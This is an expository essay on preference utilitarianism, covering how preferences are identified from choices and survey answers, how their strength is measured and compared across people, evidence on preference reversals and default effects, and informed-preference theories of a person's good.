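# Aggregating Preferences under Preference Utilitarianism: Identifying Them, Weighing Their Strength and Handling Hostile Majorities

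## What preference utilitarianism adds up

Preference utilitarianism is the moral theory that the best outcome is the one that most satisfies everyone's preferences, taken together. It belongs to the utilitarian tradition of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who wanted to maximize total happiness, understood as the balance of pleasure over pain. Preference utilitarianism also maximizes a total, but it adds up preference satisfaction instead of happiness. If a woman would rather spend a hard year finishing a book than a pleasant one at the seaside, finishing the book counts as better for her, even if the seaside would have brought her more pleasure.

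The economist John Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism as the theory a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anybody in society. The philosopher R. M. Hare derived it from the logic of moral words. He argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement prescribes for every situation of the same kind, whatever her own role in it, and so must give equal weight to everyone's equal interests. *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), a mostly critical collection, reprints chapters setting out both men's views as background. The philosopher Peter Singer took the theory over from Hare. In *Interview with Pr. Peter Singer* (Delord, 2006), he said its goal is that "beings with conscious preferences should, as far as possible, have what they prefer", with stronger preferences getting more weight.

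Singer has since gone back to a utilitarianism based on pleasure. In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) dates his first doubts to the 2011 edition of his *Practical Ethics* and credits his change of view to discussions with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, his co-author on a 2014 book about Sidgwick. He links the change to accepting that ethics is objective, which meant giving up Hare's account of moral judgement. His reasons therefore concerned, at least partly, the theory's foundation, so his change of mind is weak evidence on whether anyone can measure and add preferences.

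### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to a particular agent, and comparative because it evaluates one thing relative to another, so someone who prefers tea to coffee may like both or neither. For preference utilitarians, it is also an evaluation with all things considered. A client may favour one house design for its looks and another for its fire safety, but her preference in this sense is for the design she favours after weighing everything.

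A utility function assigns a number to each option so that options a person prefers more get higher numbers and options she is indifferent between get the same number. Such a function exists only if her preferences are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever she finds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also finds A at least as good as C.

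Real people's preferences violate both completeness and transitivity. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. The standard counterexample to transitivity is a row of a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sweet coffee is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. No utility function can represent her preferences, because her indifference requires every cup to have the same utility, while her preference requires the first to have a higher utility than the last.

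Defenders of transitivity usually reply that a rational person would not have such preferences, and they support this with the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less. The argument makes cyclic preferences look foolish, though it assumes that she will always pay for a preferred swap, however much she has already lost. It does not show that she must have a view about the panda. Missing rankings are a practical as well as a logical difficulty for a theory that adds preferences, because they leave it with no number to add.

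Even a complete and transitive ranking doesn't determine what the numbers used to represent it mean. Suppose a council asks Ana about a vacant plot of land, and she ranks a park above a library and a library above a car park. All four columns below represent that ranking correctly.

| Option | Ordinal, version 1 | Ordinal, version 2 | Cardinal, version 1 | Cardinal, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
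| Park | 3 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Library | 2 | 2 | 9 | 48 |
| Car park | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Ordinal utility shows only the ranking. The two ordinal columns carry the same information because any numbers in the same order would do, so the jump from 2 to 100 means nothing. Cardinal utility also shows how large one gap is relative to another. In both cardinal columns, the gap between park and library is one ninth of the gap between library and car park, so Ana cares a little about getting the park instead of the library and a great deal about avoiding the car park. The second cardinal column is the first one doubled, plus 30. This rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the gaps, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does. The difference between 41°C and 43°C equals the difference between 27°C and 29°C, and the two differences are still equal in Fahrenheit. Rescaling can change the ratios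 between the levels themselves, so the table doesn't show that Ana finds the park "10/9 as good" as the library; the other column gives 50/48.

The word "utility" can be confusing because its meaning has changed. For the early utilitarians, and for economists through most of the nineteenth century, it meant an amount of pleasure, and people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In the early 1900s, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to people's rankings of options, because nobody had an accurate way of measuring pleasure. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, then showed how to derive cardinal numbers from people's preferences between gambles, without referring to pleasure. In this modern sense, a high utility means that a person ranks an option high, whether or not it will please her.

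### Why preferences, and not pleasure or worth

Harsanyi compared his theory with two rivals. Hedonistic utilitarianism adds up pleasure and subtracts pain. Ideal utilitarianism, which G. E. Moore proposed, adds up "mental states of intrinsic worth", such as those that go with philosophy, science, the appreciation of art and personal friendship. If a man wants to spend his Sunday repairing a motorbike, a hedonistic utilitarian would ask how much he will enjoy it, and a follower of Moore would ask how worthwhile his state of mind will be. Harsanyi would ask how strongly the man prefers this to whatever else he could do that day.

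Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* argues against hedonism with examples of people wanting things other than their own pleasant experiences. People want real love, success and respect, and would not settle for an illusion of them, even one they could never detect. Parents make sacrifices mainly for their children's happiness, not for their own satisfaction. Harsanyi also points out that pleasure often depends on desire, whereas hedonists hold that desire depends on pleasure. A fan enjoys her team's victory because she already wanted the team to win, and the same result would not please someone who never cared.

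These examples are strong evidence against the claim that people only ever pursue pleasure, but weaker evidence against a hedonist who doesn't make that claim. She can agree that parents want their children's happiness for its own sake, and that the fan's desire comes before the pleasure, and still hold that a life goes well only so far as it is pleasant. The illusion case is a stronger objection to her view, because most people would think a deceived man is worse off, and not merely that he failed to get what he wanted. But she can reply that getting what one wants is not the same as being better off.

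Harsanyi closes the gap with a principle he called preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, he wrote in the chapter that Sen and Williams reprinted, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". It follows that if people want things other than pleasure, as in the examples, those things are good for them too. Most of the case against Moore also rests on preference autonomy. People plainly do not live only for mental states of intrinsic worth, and Harsanyi saw no way of proving that they should. He added that the criteria for identifying such states are extremely unclear. Moore's own criterion was a special "nonnatural" quality, which Harsanyi dismissed as old-fashioned metaphysics.

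Harsanyi counted the preferences a person would have with full information and careful reasoning, rather than whatever they happen to want at the moment, and he excluded those that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Correcting for ignorance still appeals indirectly to the person's own wants. But he allowed that a malicious preference might survive full information, so excluding it needs some other basis. Preference autonomy therefore does not fully determine which preferences enter his total.

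Sen and Williams made a fundamental objection to the principle, at least where economists define preference by choice. They argued that "whatever is most valuable" is a sensible answer to the question of what to choose, but "whatever I would choose" is a poor answer to the question of what is most valuable to me, because it takes the content out of valuing. The objection loses some force if a preference is an evaluation, as in the definition above, because the theory then defers to a judgement the person has already made. Preference utilitarians hold that once she has the facts and has reasoned well, there is nothing further for her judgement to be right or wrong about. Their critics think she may still be mistaken about her own good.

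They also distinguished preference autonomy from the similarly named and more familiar ideal that people should be able to choose for themselves. Suppose a housing officer assigns a tenant exactly the flat she would have picked. Her preference about flats is fully satisfied although she chose nothing, so under the theory she has lost nothing unless she also had a preference about who chose.

### Welfarism, consequentialism and sum-ranking

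So far the question has been what counts as good for one person. Utilitarianism says a good deal more than that, and Sen and Williams divided it into separate claims:

- Welfarism: the value of a state of affairs depends only on the utilities of the people in it.
- Sum-ranking: to compare two states of affairs, add up the utilities in each, and the larger sum is better.
- Consequentialism: the right action, rule or institution is the one with the best resulting state of affairs.

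Welfarism reduces everything about a society of *n* people to a list of *n* numbers, (*u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ). Sum-ranking reduces the list to one number, *W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ. Under consequentialism, the value of everything people do depends on its effect on *W*. Harsanyi used the average, *W*/*n*, while Hare preferred the total. The two rank policies the same way when the number of people is fixed, but can rank them differently when policies change that number.

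Each reduction discards information, and Sen and Williams based their criticism on what is lost. In their example for welfarism, Mr A would rather not read a certain book, and he wants even more strongly that Ms B not read it. If strength of desire measures importance, his wish about her reading outweighs his wish about his own. Many people would say that his wish about his own reading matters more, because only his own reading is his business. One can accept this and still think that nothing matters unless somebody wants it, so that desire is necessary for moral importance but does not measure it. Sen and Williams pointed out that this compromise has an awkward consequence, since a thing could be highly valuable while one person wanted it very faintly and become worthless as soon as she stopped.

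A related complaint is that welfarism treats everything a person cares about as the same kind of thing. Hare openly accepted this. He treated an ideal as a kind of desire, so that when someone makes a moral decision, her own ideals count only as one affected party's desires among others and get no extra weight for being hers. This strong form of impartiality keeps a fanatic from imposing his ideals merely because they are his. Sen and Williams object that it distorts how people think. Any sane person can set aside a mere liking, but criticising one's own ideals is different and more puzzling, since ideals are partly what one uses to criticise one's likings.

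Sum-ranking compares outcomes only by their total utility, so it ranks utilities of 5 and 5 equally with 9 and 1, no matter who has the 9. Sen and Williams compared persons in this calculation to individual petrol tanks in the statistics of a nation's petrol consumption. Hare accepted that sum-ranking ignores the distribution of utility, but denied that this leads to gross inequality of money or goods, because an extra pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, and because inequality breeds envy and hatred. His reply depends on facts about goods and does not change how sum-ranking treats the distribution of utility.

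Under consequentialism, who does what to whom does not affect how an action ranks. Two actions that lead to the same total rank equally, even if only one involves breaking a promise or harming a bystander.

Someone can reject one of these claims and keep the rest. Economists often study a rule that ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person alone, which keeps welfarism and consequentialism but drops sum-ranking. So an objection to the theory may leave most of its claims unaffected, and changing the wrong claim won't answer the objection. For instance, giving extra weight to the worse off changes sum-ranking, but it would not help Ms B unless she were badly off.

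### Identify, measure, compare, add

Applying the theory takes four steps, and the council needs all of them to decide what to do with the vacant plot. It first has to identify what people prefer, from what they do or from what they say. Next it has to measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, which means going from ordinal to cardinal numbers. Suppose it does both and finds that Ana's utilities are 10 for the park, 9 for the library and 0 for the car park. Her neighbour Ben, who drives to work, has 0 for the park, 6 for the library and 10 for the car park. Adding their utilities gives 10 for the park, 15 for the library and 10 for the car park, so the library wins.

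But Ben's numbers describe only the relative sizes of his own gaps, and the same numbers multiplied by ten would describe them equally well. With 0, 60 and 100 for Ben, the totals become 10, 69 and 100, and the council should build the car park, even though neither person's preferences have changed. The council therefore has to decide how large a step on Ben's scale is compared with one on Ana's, and it can't work that out from either person's preferences alone.

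Adding up the preferences is the last step, and it needs its own justification. Suppose the council somehow establishes that Ben does care that much more, so that 0, 60 and 100 are the right figures for him. The car park still has the highest total, with 100 for Ben and 0 for Ana. Under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off person, the council would instead choose the library, which gives Ana 9 and Ben 60.

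## Reading preferences from choices and from answers

The council can find out how Ana, Ben and everyone else rank the uses of the vacant plot by using revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices, or stated preferences, which people report when asked. Preference utilitarians care about how people evaluate the options, and both choices and answers can be poor guides to that.

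### From choices to a ranking

An observer can see which options a person has and which one she picks. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, which would have let economists stop talking about mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, though they still infer preferences from choices. In the simplest method, if Ana picks X when Y is also available, the observer infers that she finds X at least as good as Y. If she also never picks Y when X is available, he infers that she strictly prefers X to Y.

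Records of a person's choices form a ranking only if they don't contradict one another. The usual consistency condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who chooses X from a menu containing Y may choose Y from another menu containing X only if she would have been equally content with X there.

Suppose the council offers Ana a park or a library, and she picks the park. It then adds a car park to the list, and she picks the library. Her second choice puts the park and the library in the opposite order from her first, so no single ranking of the three options fits both choices.

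A few consistent choices aren't enough to establish a ranking, though. Suppose the council shows Ana only pairs, and she picks the park over the library, the library over the car park, and the car park over the park. These choices form a cycle, but they don't break the axiom, because no two menus share more than one option. She can't avoid breaking it once she has to choose from all three. If she picks the park, she contradicts her earlier choice of the car park over the park, and picking the library or the car park would also contradict an earlier choice. To be sure of a complete and transitive ranking, an observer needs consistent choices from every pair and every triple. That means four menus for three options and 165 for ten, and nobody has such a record of a real person's life.

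People can also break the axiom for sensible reasons. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest named Erna declines an apple out of politeness because it is the last piece of fruit in the basket. She would have taken it if the basket had also held an orange. In another, a visitor would rather stay for tea than go home, but he leaves when his friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because he has learned something about his friend from the offer.

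An observer can restore consistency by describing the options in more detail, so that "taking the last piece of fruit" and "taking an apple and leaving an orange" count as different options. But if he may do this whenever choices conflict, no behaviour could violate the axiom. He needs some idea of which differences matter to Erna, and he can't get that from the choices he is trying to interpret alone.

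### One vote, two opposite preferences

The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A choice between two sweets may depend on little more than which one the person prefers, but someone choosing a university course also relies on beliefs about what it will lead to. An observer who doesn't know those beliefs can't tell from her choice what she wants.

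Suppose residents vote between two developers, North and South, each of which will build either the park or the car park. Ana thinks North has an 80% chance of building the park and South a 30% chance. Ben thinks North has a 20% chance of building it and South 70%. Write *p* for the chance a voter gives each developer of building the park, and *u* for her utility. If her vote decides the matter, her expected gain from choosing North over South is

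(*p*North − *p*South) × (*u*park − *u*car park).

With their utilities from the earlier example, Ana gets (0.8 − 0.3) × (10 − 0) = 5, and Ben gets (0.2 − 0.7) × (0 − 10) = 5. Both prefer North by the same margin and vote for it, although Ana wants the park and Ben wants the car park. From the vote alone, the council learns only that the two bracketed differences have the same sign. The council would also have to know what a voter believes about the developers to work out what she wants built.

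A choice also depends on which options the person thinks she has. If the ballot lists a third developer on the back, and Ana never turns it over, her failure to vote for that developer is no evidence that she likes its plans less.

Some economists accept all this and see no problem. They take a preference to be only a summary of how someone chooses, and leave the causes of her choices to psychology. This is reasonable for predicting how many people will vote for North, but much less useful to a preference utilitarian, who wants to give Ana and Ben what they prefer and would have to build something different for each of them.

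Some preferences will also never show up in any choice. For example, Mr A wants Ms B not to read a certain book, but he may never have any say in what she reads, so someone would have to ask him to learn of this preference.

### What asking adds, and what distorts the answers

Ana's vote reflects both which outcome she would like and what she expects North to build, but the council can use a survey to ask about each separately. It can also ask about a swimming pool that nobody has offered to build, or about what should happen in another part of town.

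We can treat her answers as reports of what she finds by introspection, or as one more kind of behaviour. If they are behaviour, the earlier problem returns, because people can have reasons for giving an answer other than that it is true. If the council adds up the numbers people write down, Ben can multiply his real utilities by ten and get his car park instead of the library. Ana can exaggerate too, and the totals will then mainly reflect who was willing to exaggerate most.

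Experimenters have a partial remedy, which the economists Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. They give someone a ticket for a bet, ask for her lowest selling price, and then draw a random offer. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells at the offer. Otherwise she keeps the bet. Suppose the bet is worth $4 to her. If she asks for $5 and the offer is $4.50, she misses a sale she would have liked. If she asks for $3 and the offer is $3.50, she has to sell for less than the bet is worth to her. She therefore does best to ask for exactly what it is worth to her. But the method works because she can really sell the ticket, so it would not work for Ana, who has no park she could sell.

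Even people with no reason to lie answer differently when nothing is at stake. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) pooled 28 studies that each used one method to obtain both hypothetical and actual payments. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to actual payment was 1.35. At that ratio, someone who said she would pay £13.50 would actually pay £10. The ratios varied widely, and some were far higher than the median, so the council can't correct people's answers by dividing them all by 1.35 or any other single number.

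The wording of a question can change how people rank the options. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain one. Another group read the same programmes described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under one and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would die under the other. Only 22% of them chose the certain one. A pollster who asked only one of these questions would have found a clear majority without learning that the other wording reversed it.

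### People who choose one bet and put a higher price on the other

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports the best-known conflict between two ways of finding out what someone prefers. Participants saw pairs of bets with about the same expected value, meaning the average winnings over many plays. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. Anyone with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the one she chose.

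In the first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets and then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. In the second experiment, participants named the highest price they would pay to play. In the third, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter went through every choice and price with each of them three times, inviting them to reconsider.

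The psychologists then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and customers staked their own money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports on the 44 people who finished the experiment, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. The table gives the casino results for the favourable bets, which would make money on average.

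| Experiment | Participants | Stakes | Of choices for the safe bet, share where the long shot got the higher price | Of choices for the long shot, share where the safe bet got the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 173 students | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Second (buying prices) | 66 students | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Third | 14 students | Real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino | 44 gamblers | Real | 81% | 10% |

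If people were just careless or indifferent, the two kinds of reversal should be about equally common. The students in the first experiment were also not indifferent. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, and their preferences for safe bets averaged 3.10 when they later priced those bets lower and 3.06 when they priced them higher.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think this happens because people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The long shot has the bigger prize, so it ends up with the higher price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment fits this account. The larger the long shot's prize was compared with the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prize was almost unrelated to which bet they chose (−0.03).

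The casino also offered unfavourable bets, and gamblers were willing to pay too much to get rid of the long shots, as if they were starting from the large amount they could lose. If they had named high prices for the favourable bets just to seem shrewd or to keep playing, they would have offered too little to get rid of the unfavourable ones.

Economists were suspicious of preference reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) described their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted. Kim and Hoffman later let people watch the bets being played before deciding, in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*. This made the usual reversal less frequent, though it stayed more common than the opposite one. Collins and James (2015) note that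 Cox and Grether got fewer reversals in 1996 by replacing individual pricing with markets of several people.

In a more recent replication, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) used a safe bet, with a 70% chance of £15, and a long shot, with a 30% chance of £40. They had 101 people choose between each bet and nine sure amounts from £4 to £12, four times each, and inferred the bets' values from these choices. Someone who takes a bet over £7 about half the time, for example, values it at roughly £7. Participants picked the safe bet over the long shot in 83% of direct choices, and the median inferred value was a little over £9 for the safe bet and £7 for the long shot. Only 10 of the 101 showed a strict reversal in either direction. When asked for their valuations directly, with incentives to be honest, the same people showed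 the familiar strong pattern of reversals. Most participants' choices therefore fitted a single ranking, and the reversals came mainly from asking people to name a figure.

Expressing the figure in money seems to matter. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants' cash equivalents for risky or long-delayed payments were higher than their direct choices implied. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that a government relying on people's stated willingness to pay might prioritize environmental projects that its citizens would not choose.

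It is still unclear how much of this is instability and how much is noise. Suppose everyone in a group slightly prefers the safe bet, but people make more mistakes when choosing than when pricing. They might choose it 60% of the time and price it higher 90% of the time, even though their preference is stable. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which pairs of percentages stable preferences could produce, and used these to check 323 earlier experiments. Even on their strictest assumptions, they could statistically rule out stable preferences in only 20% of the experiments.

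That test is weak, however, because it uses only group percentages. With data linking each person's choices to her valuations, and the added assumption that tastes and errors follow a bell curve, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. People seemed more cautious when choosing in about half the groups and more cautious when valuing in the other half. So there is good evidence that the method affects the answer, but weaker evidence that it always does so in the way Lichtenstein and Slovic described.

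### Choices that follow the default

Even important decisions, with plenty of time and real money involved, can depend on which option is the default. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company whose employees had to sign up for its pension plan until it began enrolling new employees automatically and letting them opt out. The economic terms of the plan stayed the same. Of those who joined the company under automatic enrolment, 86% were in the plan, against 49% of those who had joined in the year before the change. Many of the automatically enrolled also kept the company's preset contribution of 3% of pay into a low-risk money market fund, which few earlier employees had chosen for themselves.

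In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues describe a general tendency to stick with an option one has already chosen, but somebody else had made the choice for these employees. Madrian and Shea suggest they stuck with it either out of inertia, because they put off the paperwork, or because they took the preset contribution for advice from the company, in which case the default changed what they believed about the plan. Either way, an observer who reads preferences straight from enrolment would conclude that about half of new employees didn't want a pension one year and that most new employees wanted one the next.

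### Counting only what holds across situations

The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to use choices even when they are inconsistent. They describe a choice situation by its menu and its ancillary conditions, which are features such as the default, the wording or the order of the options that may affect what someone picks but that an evaluator has no reason to care about. Option X then counts as better for a person than Y only if she never chooses Y when X is available. If she picks Y under one default and X under another, the rule doesn't rank them.

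The resulting ranking can't be circular. Suppose the rule put X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Offered all three, the person could not choose Y because X is available, Z because Y is available, or X because Z is available. But she has to choose something, so at least one of the three rankings must be wrong. This is an advantage because the evaluator gets some usable rankings even from people who are easily swayed.

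We can apply the rule to the pension plan by assuming that the two groups of employees were alike, and that anyone who would sign up unprompted would also stay in if enrolled. On those assumptions, 49% would be in the plan under either arrangement, so by the rule, being in it is better for them. Another 14% would be out under either, so staying out is better for them. The remaining 37% go along with whatever the company has set up, and the rule gives them no ranking. They are the only people whose outcome depends on the default, so the rule doesn't help a company work out which default would satisfy more preferences.

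Bernheim and Rangel allow an evaluator to shrink these gaps by discarding situations in which people choose badly. If she discards automatic enrolment because employees mistook the default for advice, she concludes that the 37% prefer staying out. If she discards the old system because people kept putting off the form, she concludes that they prefer being in. Both explanations are plausible, and both may be true of the same person. The choices themselves can't show which situation to discard. Evidence about what employees understood could help, but the evaluator must also judge what counts as choosing badly.

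Choices that agree across situations can also mislead. Someone who wrongly believes that the company will keep her contributions if she leaves might refuse the pension under every default and every wording. Under the rule, she would then count as better off without it, unless the evaluator first corrects for the false belief. The evaluator also has to decide what belongs to the option and what is only an ancillary condition. If the orange in Erna's basket is part of the setting, then she takes the apple in one setting and declines it in the other, and the rule can't determine whether she is better off with the apple. If leaving some fruit for others is part of what she is choosing, her behaviour is consistent and the rule can rank her options.

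## Which preferences count towards a person's good

An employee who stays out of the pension plan because she wrongly thinks the company will keep her money gets what she chose but ends up poorer. Preference theories of a person's good correct for such mistakes before counting her preferences. Many also leave out preferences about things remote from the person's own life, and some philosophers want to discount preferences that people formed by getting used to having very little. These adjustments make the theories' conclusions more believable, but each could also replace the person's own judgement with someone else's.

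### Mistakes about the facts

*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) gives the example of Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and mistakenly believes he must leave home at 6 to do so. He would rather stay at home longer, and leaving at 6.30 would get him there in time. His preference for leaving at 6 is defective by his own standards, because he holds it only for the sake of catching the train. Once he learns how long the journey takes, he loses the preference without anyone telling him what to value.

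Harsanyi makes the same kind of correction. In the 1977 essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he defined a person's true preferences as those she would have if she had full information, reasoned carefully and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Her manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, may differ from them because of a false belief, careless logic or a strong emotion at the time.

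By 1992, Harsanyi was calling true preferences "informed preferences". In his example, Ron has severe pneumonia. Medication A would work best and medication B would do almost nothing, but Ron thinks B is better and asks for it. His informed preference is therefore for A, although his actual preference is for B.

Harsanyi accepted, however, that an observer can only use the best information she has, so two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will attribute different informed preferences to Ron. Ron would use the information that led him to ask for B, so he would see no difference between his informed preference and his actual one, and only other people could make the correction until he learned more.

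Harsanyi suggested two ways for them to do it. Ron's doctor can reason from Ron's own aims, since Ron wants to recover and A is more likely to cure him. Or an observer can look at what knowledgeable people prefer. If most people who know about some benefit value it highly, and one man shows no interest in it, Harsanyi thought it reasonable to assume that he would value it too if he knew more, unless something prevents him from enjoying it. The second method uses other people's preferences as evidence of his, so it will go wrong for anyone with really unusual tastes.

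The philosopher James Griffin raised a difficulty about tastes a person has not yet acquired. Someone who dislikes caviar might love it after training his palate, so a theory of informed preferences seems to imply that he would benefit from eating it now. Harsanyi replied that this fails to distinguish eating caviar with a trained palate from eating it with an untrained one. A fully informed person would like only the first, so eating caviar now would not benefit him.

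### Addicts, compulsions and pretences

Addiction is a harder case because an addict may already know all the facts. Harsanyi would go by what the addict decides after careful reflection. If the addict concludes that he would be better off without the drug, and shows he is serious by seeking medical help, then stopping is his informed preference, even if he seldom resists the urge. If he concludes after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi has to accept that as well. Preferences can also differ among patients in severe pain. Most would presumably want strong painkillers, but Freud refused them in his last illness because he wanted to think clearly.

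This takes Harsanyi far from inferring preferences from behaviour. He imagined a heavy smoker, Jack, who has decided to quit but keeps smoking. Jack's desire to smoke may be stronger than his desire to quit in that he feels it more intensely, and it is certainly stronger in that he usually acts on it. But if he could choose which of the two desires to satisfy, he would choose the desire to quit, and for Harsanyi that makes quitting his preference, even though his behaviour suggests otherwise.

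The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test that doesn't rely on the person's verdict. In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, the person repeatedly imagines, as vividly as possible, the likely consequences of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. The desire is rational if it survives this process. So if a smoker's craving fades as he keeps picturing a hospital ward, it was irrational. Harsanyi objected that an addict's craving might well survive, and would then count as rational even though the addict had concluded that he would be better off without it. He saw no reason why an "arbitrary psychological procedure" should overrule the addict's own judgement. This is a good objection to treating survival as enough to make a desire rational, but Brandt's test could still be useful evidence, since a person can be wrong about how carefully he has reflected.

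Harsanyi also excluded what he called spurious preferences, such as a fashionable taste that people have pretended to have for so long that they come to believe in it. Excluding such a taste fits easily with his theory, because these people really prefer something else. He also had in mind compulsions, such as washing one's hands astonishingly often for no obvious reason. He admitted that an observer may struggle to tell a disturbance from a genuine but very unusual preference, and suggested that the more pointless the behaviour looks, the more likely it is to be a disturbance. He applied this to the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass.

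The example shows how easily an outside standard can get into the theory. Greaves and Lederman warn that a preference theory can't make it a condition of rationality that a life spent counting grass is worthless, because that claim about worth, rather than the person's preferences, would then determine what is good for them. Harsanyi inferred illness from pointlessness, which is slightly different. But if the grass-counter is calm, knows the facts and has no wish to stop, the only remaining reason to call him ill is that other people see no point in what he does.

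Elsewhere Harsanyi set stricter limits on when an observer may call a preference mistaken. He described a gifted young man, Peter, who could become either a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer may say Peter chose wrongly if he has misjudged his abilities, his job prospects or how long his interest will last, but not on the grounds that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable. By that standard, the grass-counter's preference should count too.

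### An adviser who knows everything

What a fully informed person wants for herself can be a bad guide to what is good for someone less informed. A woman who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but a lost visitor does. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what a person's fully informed self would want for her actual self. Shemmer (2011) expresses this idea in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* as the claim that something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating her situation, would want her to want it.

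The informed self is then an adviser to the actual person, and Shemmer argues that this limits what it can recommend. It can't want her to have a desire that would be irrational for her, so she must be able to acquire the desire rationally. The desires it can reasonably want her to have therefore depend on what information it could reliably convey to her. If the adviser knows that a medicine that looks unpromising would save her life, but could never give her good reason to believe this, it couldn't reasonably want her to want the medicine, even though the medicine would plainly be good for her.

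Another question is why a preference theorist should correct people's preferences at all. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses an argument by David Enoch, who compares preferences to a watch. People check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if people's preferences make things good for them, there seems to be no reason to correct those preferences. If preferences only help people find out what is good for them, something else must make it good.

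Sobel replies that the extra information is meant to ensure that her preference responds to what the option is really like. Someone testing ice cream has the tasters cleanse their palates so that lingering tastes, such as toothpaste, don't affect their judgement. The tester can do this without believing that one flavour ought to win. This seems a good answer for a man who has never tried pineapple and would love it. It explains why facts about the options matter, but gives less support to Harsanyi's requirement of a suitable state of mind.

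Sobel himself had argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that such an account could not work. Suppose Lena must choose between staying in the fishing village where she grew up and becoming a surgeon abroad. Her adviser has to know what both lives would be like, and a written report may leave out what can be learned only by living them. If the adviser lives both, one after the other, memories of the first will affect the experience of the second. Someone who remembers years in operating theatres will not experience the village as Lena would if she had never left, and memories of the village will likewise affect how the adviser experiences the surgeon's life. The verdict may therefore depend on which life came first.

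Perhaps the adviser could forget each life before starting the next. It would then experience each life without remembering the other, but its judgements at different times might conflict, and it would still need to consider the two lives together to compare them. According to Murphy (1999), Sobel concluded that the limitations the theory removes play a fundamental part in shaping how people value things.

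Connie Rosati raised two related objections in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates the first with the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this affects them, her adviser must be able to empathise with them. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what such an adviser wants. Norlin suggests that, similarly, a woman who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it.

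Railton's theory has a partial answer, because the adviser is supposed to consider what would be good for her as she is, a person without empathy. But the adviser's sympathies will still affect what it wants for her. This matters because much of the appeal of preference theories comes from the link between a person's good and her motives. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, points out that without such a link it is unclear why she should care about her own good.

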